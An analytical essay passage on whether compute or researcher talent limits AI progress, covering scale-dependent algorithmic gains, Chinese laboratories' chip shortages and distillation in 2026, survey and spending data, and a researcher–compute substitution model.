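The team then extrapolated its curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for a notable 2023 model. At that scale, switching to the Transformer increases efficiency by a factor of 352, the corrected rule by 3.7, and all the scale-independent changes together by 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. A laboratory that had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold.

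These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The models in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight V100 chips. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho objects that the team extends its curves by about five orders of magnitude, but still finds that the results are evidence for scale dependence. In the team's own checks, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger and the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP stays fixed. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in both cases.

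The 88 percent may even be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts designs save a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other studies in which this gain also rises with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. However, Gundlach's team ran no experiments on training data and covered methods only up to 2023, before reasoning models. Nobody has yet made comparable measurements of how the gains from reinforcement learning change with scale.

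### Finding an idea and confirming it

The Transformer shows how both studies can be right. Its inventors used eight chips, well under Barnett's hardware cap. But Gundlach estimates that it cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute budgets and more than 350 at 2023 budgets. Researchers in a country with very few chips could have invented it, but they would have gained less from it than competitors with thousands.

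Researchers with less computing power would also have had more trouble recognizing which of their ideas were valuable. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish compute-independent advances, which help about equally at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which improve large models but do little for small ones or even make them worse. They tested several advances of each kind on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and measured the compute-equivalent gain over an unmodified model of the same size.

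| Change | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A gain below 1 means the change increased the compute needed. Sparse attention, in which the model looks back at only some of the earlier tokens, nearly doubled the compute needed in the smaller model, and a team without the compute for a larger test would probably have dropped it. In the larger model, the reported gain was just under 1. The true gain may be higher, because the larger model finished with a lower error with sparse attention than without it, which by the study's own definition should give a gain above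 1.

The combined gain from the supposedly independent changes also differed between the two model sizes, falling by almost half, from 3.48 to 1.80. The experiment used only two model sizes and fairly short training runs, so it can't establish that advances come in two distinct types. It is better evidence that a small test can overstate or understate a gain.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls cannot stop progress, because a country with a fixed stock of chips could still find and use compute-independent advances. In their review of earlier papers, however, the biggest gains were compute-dependent. The Transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts designs by 7 to 11, compared with about 1.7 each for layer normalization and rotary encoding. FlashAttention saves time without saving FLOP, by reorganizing how a chip moves data during the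 attention calculation. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, and a laboratory short of chips benefits from that as much as from a reduction in FLOP.

People who train frontier models describe the same problem with small tests. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory has to find out whether a method works at large scale before it commits thousands of chips for two months, which is why DeepSeek ran trillion-token trials of 8-bit training before using it for V3. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method could also make small models worse and large ones better, and a laboratory that tested only small models would miss it.

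Skilled researchers can avoid some large training runs by training a series of small models, fitting a curve and predicting how a method will perform at a larger size, as Gundlach's team did with eight chips. Someone still has to judge whether the curve will hold. Forethought argues that more compute reduces the need for such judgment. If nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps a factor of 100 with today's compute, and the advantage would be obvious. In a small test, careful tuning of the LSTM might hide the difference.

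A chip shortage would then make good judgment about ideas more valuable. It would also give a rival laboratory a reason to hire people from the best-equipped companies. These people know which methods worked in large tests and which failed, and failures seldom appear in papers.

### Wider access and a larger lead

Heim and Huang's distinction between an access effect and a performance effect comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The paper treats a model's performance as a function of the compute that went into it, and compute as a function of money spent. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware both increase the performance that a given amount of money can buy. In 2017, training a program to classify images in a standard test with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, so many more people could afford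 it (the access effect), and anyone still willing to spend $1,000 could train something better (the performance effect).

In this model the largest spenders keep reaching new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread, unless performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra compute barely improves them and everyone can catch up. In direct competition, by contrast, a small lead may bring most of the reward. Pilz and colleagues give trading as an example.

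Pilz and colleagues begin by assuming that an improvement helps everyone equally. They add that leaders may keep some methods to themselves, which widens the gap. Even without secrecy, the gap widens when an improvement helps more at larger scale. In the example of the LSTM and the Transformer, one team had about 30 times as much compute as the other. Switching to the Transformer was equivalent to multiplying the smaller team's compute by 8 and the larger team's by 29. Measured by the compute an LSTM would have needed to match each team's results, the lead grew from 30-fold to roughly 100-fold, although both teams used the same published idea.

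Data on released models are consistent with this. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related the scores of 809 models on a broad knowledge test to their training compute, release date and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. The compute used to train the best-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold. Methods mattered far more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold.

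Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of compute for some of the largest closed models, but scale remained the main factor when they left those models out. They also excluded reasoning models, so their result is little evidence about the kind of training that produced R1.

In their comparison of companies, they estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft got about 60 times as much. DeepSeek's advantage is smaller than its reputation would suggest and could be due to chance. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on text written by other models, and the estimate leaves out the compute behind those models, so some of Microsoft's apparent efficiency comes from other developers' compute. Distillation has the same effect. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities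 with 3 percent of the training compute, but could not have been made without the larger model.

### How fast the methods improve

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves differ by more than a factor of ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the improvement at roughly 2- to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 5-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and arrives at about 2.5-fold. In his February newsletter, Ho raised his best guess to 10-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2- to 50-fold, because he now tries to include post-training. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate.

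The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher tracks the least training compute any model has used to match a level others have already reached, so the 60-fold rate describes progress by followers. Tadepalli gives most weight to the compute needed to run a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make this compute about 3 times more efficient each year. That rate matters more for serving users than for training the next model.

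In a controlled experiment, Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*) found a much lower figure. They trained small models with combinations of published model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Over the six years, better text improved efficiency 12.0-fold and better designs improved it 3.7-fold. The newest design and text together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in all, well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two factors would give.

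If this result holds for frontier models, it would help a laboratory with few chips, because selecting better text takes judgment and many small experiments. Patel and Han doubt that it holds, because large models have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text and may benefit less from careful filtering. The new designs may also matter more than the experiment shows, because many of them keep very large training runs from failing or becoming too slow, which are problems small runs don't have.

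How long a chip advantage lasts depends heavily on which of these rates is right. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and learns every new method immediately. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, the rival needs two and a half years to match what the leader can train today. At 10-fold it needs one year, and at 60-fold less than seven months. The wait is longer if some of the gain appears only at the leader's scale. The highest rate may also depend on the leader, since followers can learn from its published methods and its models' outputs. If the leader's training runs keep growing fivefold a year, even at Ho's 10-fold rate the rival reaches a level that the leader passed a year earlier.

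## Chinese laboratories in 2026: skilled teams short of chips

In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng answered questions from investors online. DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time, nearly two years after he had said that money was never its problem. According to minutes and a transcript that spread on the Chinese internet in July, Liang put DeepSeek's computing power at a twentieth of what the leading American companies have, and thought this gap explained their other advantages, including in talent.

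### What Liang reportedly told investors

"The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," Liang said, according to the minutes, which the business news service Yicai saw (Zhang, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). He attributed all the differences in talent, model capabilities and applications to computing power. He said China had less of it because of the American controls and because its companies invested less. He added that salaries were a fairly small share of spending.

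DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, the generation that includes the H100, and most of it had arrived in the previous two months. Liang thought DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and wanted to cut the gap to three to six months. According to another account of the meeting, the gap was about two years.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg had not verified them when it reported that DeepSeek had suspended its next round of fundraising (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors. That suggests the minutes have some basis in what he said, though individual numbers could still be wrong.

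The chip figure is lower than outsiders believed in early 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated then that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, including 30,000 of the weak H20s. Counting an H20 as 0.15 of an H100, that stock would equal about 24,500 H100s, but according to the minutes, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 until the spring of 2026. SemiAnalysis may have counted too many, or included chips that the parent hedge fund kept for itself. If the lower number is right, the final V3 run probably used at least a fifth of the company's chips, not 4 percent, and the team achieved its results with fewer chips than most people thought.

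Liang also said the largest models had roughly 800 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, while China's most advanced had tens of billions. American laboratories don't publish these numbers, so his 800 billion figure is presumably an estimate. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that large even if it spent all its new funding, about $7.4 billion, on computing power.

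Training a model with 800 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at six operations per active parameter per token. That is roughly 50 times as much as V3 needed. If 20,000 H-series chips each ran as fast as the chips that trained V3, the run would take more than nine months and leave no chips for experiments or users. But it would cost only about $270 million at the rental price DeepSeek once assumed, $2 per chip per hour. Liang's claim about money is plausible only if he meant the whole program, including the experiments before the final run and the chips to serve the model afterwards, or if DeepSeek can't get chips at close to that price.

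### How a shortage of chips becomes a shortage of skill

People learn to train very large models mostly by doing it. Methods can look better or worse in small tests than they are at full scale, so a researcher who has run only small tests has less to go on when deciding what to try on a large model. Large clusters also have their own problems, since one slow machine can hold up thousands of others and restarting after a fault wastes time on all of them. An engineer who has dealt with such failures on 100,000 chips has learned things that an equally gifted engineer with 5,000 chips could not. The first engineer would seem more talented, even though the difference came from hardware.

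Access to chips also affects where researchers work. Dan Wang writes in *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, that many Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher salaries, talented colleagues and much more compute. A chip shortage can therefore drive away some of a country's best people and slow the training of those who stay.

If the talent gap arises because researchers have too few chips to learn on, export controls already limit a rival's expertise, and more chips would eventually fix both shortages. The few people who have run very large experiments abroad would also be hard for China to replace, because a rival with few chips can train good mathematicians and programmers but can't give them experience of a 100,000-chip run.

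Liang's other answers suggest that compute isn't the only limit. In The Low Down's translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he says that exploratory research "needs very few" chips and mainly needs ideas. He also describes a shortage of high-quality training data prepared by people. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on this. The Americans had started earlier, and Liang thought China could expand the work only at a certain pace, with a ceiling that "isn't set by money or cards" (chips). Elsewhere he complains that DeepSeek can't pay for as much of this data as American companies can. He was therefore inconsistent about whether money limits the work, but he didn't name chips as the limit in either answer.

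Liang expected any shortage of AI talent to pass within two or three years, because companies train people quickly. He was talking about the industry as a whole, where most jobs don't require experience of frontier training. GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) reports that investors in his company, DeepSeek, had to promise not to recruit its employees or encourage them to found competitors. The condition is compatible with his forecast, because a researcher who left DeepSeek for Tencent, one of the investors, would be a loss to DeepSeek but not to China.

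### Complaints about chips, and better evidence

Other Chinese executives have made the same complaint. In January, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported that the industry had become more sober about the compute gap with the United States. In June, Feith's testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), listed leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other firms who had publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions. Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, was arguing for stricter controls and took the complaints as proof that the existing ones worked.

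The executives had their own reasons to stress the shortage of chips. An investor's money can buy hardware faster than experience, so a founder raising funds would rather blame a lag on compute than on the staff. Chinese companies also need Beijing's permission to import Nvidia chips, and saying they are short of chips might help them get it. A shortage imposed by Washington is also a less embarrassing explanation for a lag than bad management.

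Companies' actions are more convincing evidence. Asking prices for H200 servers in mainland China tripled within a year. In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because demand inside China exceeded its supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). It did so despite having strong reasons to want foreign customers. This evidence shows that chips are scarce in China, but it doesn't rule out that experienced researchers are scarce too.

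Chinese labs are also short of chips partly because they have less money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the position of Chinese startups to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, a gap that would remain if the controls were lifted.

### How much compute China has

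Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. This measure leaves out memory and software, so it tends to overstate the performance of Chinese chips, whose software is less mature, and understate that of the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but good at running models for users.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every known source of China's computing power and estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's.

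| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2,800,000** | **1,800,000–4,800,000** |

A colleague's separate estimate, based on what Chinese models and their users need, came to nearly the same total. Both estimates depend on guesses, and the two largest uncertainties are smuggling and rental, which the parties involved try to hide. News of one smuggling case involving executives of the server maker Supermicro raised the central estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

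Feith cites a higher estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about a third of China's compute. In ChinaTalk's table, smuggled chips make up a sixth of the total, or a quarter if rented chips are excluded. Over a third of the total is rented, so the November rule against such rentals could matter more than all the chips Chinese factories can make in a year.

Those factories are far behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to sell 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Somala and Bye (2026) put the difference at roughly 25-fold in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* China's share of the existing stock is much larger than Huawei's share of new production because the stock includes many foreign chips. If China had to depend on Huawei alone, its share of the stock would shrink every year.

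The gap in computing power between the largest Chinese and American sites is wider than the gap between the national totals. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest AI data centers in China, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger, or about eight times as much if Horinger is at the top of its range.

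According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the Horinger campus has cost $6.4 billion so far and should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Estimates of the overall American advantage are lower. Wang puts it at about seven to one, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at nine to one. The data site *US vs China* gives seven or eight to one, based on a 2025 cluster count that covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity.

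DeepSeek's ratio of one to twenty is worse than any of these because Chinese compute is spread over many companies. DeepSeek's 20,000 chips are less than 1 percent of ChinaTalk's total. Liang complained to investors that the United States had perhaps three companies building foundation models while China had far too many, all doing the same work. DeepSeek's shortage therefore has a domestic cause as well. The Chinese government could give one laboratory many times as many chips as DeepSeek has, but it would have to take them from companies that are using them to serve customers.

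### What Chinese laboratories have built

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026 and said it had adapted the model to Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that some of the training had run on them. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, points out that "training" covers several stages and that Huawei did not specify which of them used its chips.

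Huawei's Ascend chips are much better at some stages of AI work than others. Generating text depends largely on how fast a chip can move data through its memory, and at this stage one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascends. Pretraining requires far more arithmetic, and all the chips must keep exchanging their results. Cunningham puts the ratio for pretraining at eight or ten to one. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training. There is no good evidence that they were used to pretrain V4.

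At the end of July DeepSeek updated V4-Flash without changing its size or design. DeepSeek says more post-training made the small model substantially better than April's V4-Pro at several programming and agent tasks, in which a model carries out work in many steps. That is a large gain in three months, and it came from a stage of training that suits Chinese chips. Reinforcement learning mostly involves generating possible answers, which is similar to serving users. It also benefits from people who can design good tasks and data. A shortage of Nvidia chips probably holds back this kind of progress less than it does larger models.

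Meituan, best known for food delivery, has gone further with Chinese hardware. It disclosed that it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Only about 48 billion of the parameters are active for each token, so training on 35 trillion tokens used about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as V3. Cunningham estimates that the final run took about 33 days. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800 and that memory was the main bottleneck. Its engineers split the work across the cluster in six ways and added a large block that stores common word patterns, which uses memory to save calculation.

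LongCat is a strong example of how engineers can make up for poor chips and how much that takes. Meituan did not publish how long training actually took or how efficiently the chips ran. In outside tests, the model scores near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models.

Kimi K3, from the Beijing laboratory Moonshot AI, comes closer, and some Western commentators consider it a frontier model. It has 104 billion active parameters, more than the "tens of billions" in the DeepSeek minutes. If it was trained on as much text as LongCat, it took a little over twice as much compute. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could repeat the run in about seven weeks, or up to 21 weeks if the cluster performed badly. However, the final run may use a fifth or less of the program's total compute, so a laboratory would need the cluster for most of a year. DeepSeek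 and Moonshot still seem to reserve their Nvidia chips for the most important training.

### Why estimates of the lag disagree

Most outside estimates put Chinese models closer to the frontier than Liang thought. Wang estimates that American laboratories lead by six to nine months. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission in April that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind. Brookings puts the gap at "several months or more". *US vs China* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found a difference of just 2.7 percentage points between the two countries' best models.

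A gap in test scores can't be converted directly into months of lag. When the best models approach the top of a test's scale, a much better model scores only slightly higher. Long tasks with many steps usually produce larger gaps, so the same two models can look nearly equal or a generation apart depending on the tests chosen.

Public comparisons also leave out models that the public can't use. Lohn mentions Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had not made generally available as of April. If American companies hold back their best models for months, a comparison of released models understates their lead. Chinese companies may hold models back as well, but they have fewer chips for training models they don't release.

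Liang may also have meant something different by a lag. Lohn and Wang seem to measure how long ago an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Liang was speaking for one company with a twentieth of its competitors' compute, and may have meant how long it would need to reach their present level. Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance tenfold each year. At that rate, making up a 20-fold disadvantage takes about 16 months, which is within Liang's range.

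On that assumption, compute alone could explain the whole lag, even if the researchers were equally talented. But at 2.5-fold a year, the same disadvantage would take more than three years to make up. DeepSeek would then be far closer to the frontier than its chips could explain, and either its researchers or American models would have to account for the difference.

The main reason for the disagreement is that a country's best model is a poor measure of its whole industry. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products at once or produce them in large quantities. Similarly, limited compute restricts how many of a country's companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many people can use those models.

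RAND therefore expected China to match American models during 2025 and did not think that would mean the controls had failed. If later estimates of the lag are right, RAND was too optimistic about China. Its reasoning still fits 2026 well. Horinger has more than enough chips for a training run like K3's, and China has a few sites of that size, but the United States has far more compute to spread among experiments and users. RAND also expected the controls to affect individual models more as training runs grew. It estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, and Horinger has about 105,000.

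### Distillation as another explanation

Chinese models could also be close to American ones because of distillation, in which developers train their own models on a stronger model's answers. The company that built the stronger model has already paid for the researchers, failed experiments and large training runs. A developer copying it pays for the questions and a comparatively short round of training, using methods that any competent team knows, and so needs neither frontier researchers nor the compute of a frontier training run.

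Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of distilling their models, as Lohn told the commission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek. In April the White House published a memo about the problem, and senators introduced a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Feith called distillation "the mass IP theft of the AI age" and complained that the government had done nothing beyond naming it. Lohn was not certain that American rules on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation.

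The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and they have a policy to defend. Anthropic, for example, also wants to close loopholes in access to American compute that it argues would help Chinese companies catch up. But a leak of its code in the spring showed that it had built a defense meant to spoil models trained on its outputs, so it probably believed the problem was real. DeepSeek's 2025 denial concerned only R1's reasoning examples, so it doesn't address the 2026 accusations or cover V4.

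Even if the accusations are true, distillation can't explain all of the Chinese laboratories' progress. A developer that copies another model still needs a capable base model, and Meituan's run suggests that Chinese companies can pretrain one on their own chips. DeepSeek also couldn't have learned from another model's answers how to compress its attention memory or train with 8-bit numbers. Distillation mostly helps a follower, because a model trained only on another's answers is unlikely to overtake it. The follower also can't distill a model it can't query, such as Mythos in April.

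How much American models contributed to DeepSeek's results matters for the choice between targeting researchers and targeting chips. DeepSeek claims to have achieved comparable results with a twentieth of the compute. If those results came partly from American models, DeepSeek also benefited from the compute used to train them, and its researchers' skill made up for less of the difference than the ratio suggests. Hiring those researchers away would then slow DeepSeek less than cutting off its access to the models.

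Tighter American defenses against distillation may show how much Chinese laboratories depend on it. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing a crackdown on distillation, export controls and China's still-maturing chip industry. If the gap widens in 2027, distillation probably helped Chinese laboratories a good deal. But the rule against renting chips abroad also took effect in November, so it will be difficult to tell whether reduced distillation or reduced access to compute is holding them back.

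## What surveys, spending and pay reveal about the scarcer input

In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University asked AI researchers in the United States what limited their work. The results, published in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*, show that they complained more about a lack of skilled people and data than about a lack of chips. But few of the respondents were doing the kind of work that DeepSeek or OpenAI does.

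### What researchers told CSET

For the survey in *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues collected email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and added 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. From this list of about 31,000, they got 533 responses, 410 of them complete. Two-thirds of the people who completed the survey worked at universities and 29 percent in industry.

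When asked about the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field, 90 percent of respondents rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. If their current project's budget doubled, 52 percent would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute.

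The 90 percent figure is weak evidence of scarcity, because an input can be essential even when it is plentiful. The budget question is better evidence because it concerns what people would buy next, but the answer depends on the size of the budget. Doubling a university grant might pay for another doctoral student or two, while a frontier training run would cost far more than any such grant.

Respondents who already used a lot of compute worried more about getting enough of it. Very few had worked at the scale of a frontier laboratory. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), but so few respondents had used more than 500,000 on their largest project that Gelles and colleagues grouped them with everyone above 50,000.

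In AIhub's interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita explained that academics with little compute had already adapted by choosing subfields and projects that didn't need much. One respondent wrote that they deliberately avoided projects that a lack of compute or data would block, and that there were several lifetimes' worth of others. A researcher like that would truthfully report no shortage of chips, but couldn't build a frontier model without them.

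Micah Musser, lead author of the 2023 survey report, called large language models "important but anomalous" in an article for The Hill. The conference paper says that compute constrains progress on such models, but that this affects a small minority of researchers. CSET concluded that restricting compute might slow some kinds of research more than others. A government concerned with the whole of AI research therefore has good reason not to rely on compute alone, but that minority matters much more to a government trying to slow a rival's frontier models.

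The field has also changed since 2022. In May 2023 CSET still thought that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute that year and, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about 90 times the 2023 rate.

### What laboratories buy

Company accounts give some idea of what matters to the people CSET's survey mostly missed. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed figures when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

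| Spending in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Compute for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| **Compute as a share of the total** | **70%** | **57%** | **62%** |

All three companies spent more on compute than on everything else combined. Yet AI companies offer some of the highest pay in the technology industry, as Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* points out. The Anthropic figures are less certain than those for the other two companies because they come from press reports of its projections.

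A large bill for an input shows how much a company values having more of it, but doesn't by itself make the input scarce. A company that can buy as much as it likes will keep adding chips until the last dollar spent on them helps as much as the last dollar spent on people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in that case, if compute makes up two-thirds of research spending and staff one-third, 1 percent more compute increases research effort by about 0.67 percent and 1 percent more staff by about 0.33 percent. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives two-thirds as its central guess for compute's share at frontier laboratories, with a range of 59 to 75 percent.

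The calculation assumes that companies can buy all the chips they want at the going price. Chinese companies can't, so another chip is worth more to them than they pay for it, and their accounts understate how much compute limits them. American companies are short of chips too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that the industry could not meet demand even though the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. According to the market research firm Sacra, Anthropic's profit margin fell in the third quarter, and the company attributed this mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

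Anthropic also keeps chips for research when it could use them to earn money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) calculates that at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, whose usage it was already rationing. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

Compute's share of spending is becoming harder to interpret because companies now use some of their chips to run AI systems that do researchers' work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes using the share to track this automation. A company whose compute bill grows faster than its payroll may be replacing scarce researchers as well as running more experiments.

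Most research compute goes to work other than training the models that companies release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. If DeepSeek divided its spending similarly, the $5.6 million for V3's final training implies a total between $25 million and $58 million.

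A follower should be able to skip some experiments. MiniMax's higher figure fits this, and Anthropic had accused the company of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its figure is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and it falls to about 12 percent without the company's video models. Even with what they learn from others, both Chinese companies spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* takes this as evidence that copying doesn't remove the need for experiment compute.

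### A formula for researchers and compute

Spending shares show what a little more of each input would add, but not what would happen to a laboratory that lost half its researchers or nine-tenths of its chips. That depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knew of no good estimate of how easily this happens. Whitfill and Wu (2025) later tried to provide one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

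They describe the speed at which a laboratory's algorithms improve as

speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms the laboratory already has, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ captures whether improvements become easier or harder to find as the algorithms get better. F is research effort, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for the waste when many people work at the same time. Research effort depends on the two inputs:

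F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is researchers' labor, γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, more researchers can largely make up for missing compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ). As σ approaches 0, the scarcer input sets the limit, as the oven did in the bakery with five bakers and one oven.

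Economists can estimate σ from the way companies respond to prices. If researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will multiply its compute per researcher by 2^σ. That factor is 2 if σ is 1, and about 6 if σ is 2.58. If σ is 0, the ratio doesn't change, because the company can't substitute compute for researchers.

Whitfill and Wu collected data for 2014 to 2024 on wages, staff, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their main estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so researchers and compute appeared to be easy to substitute for each other.

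### Why the same data give two answers

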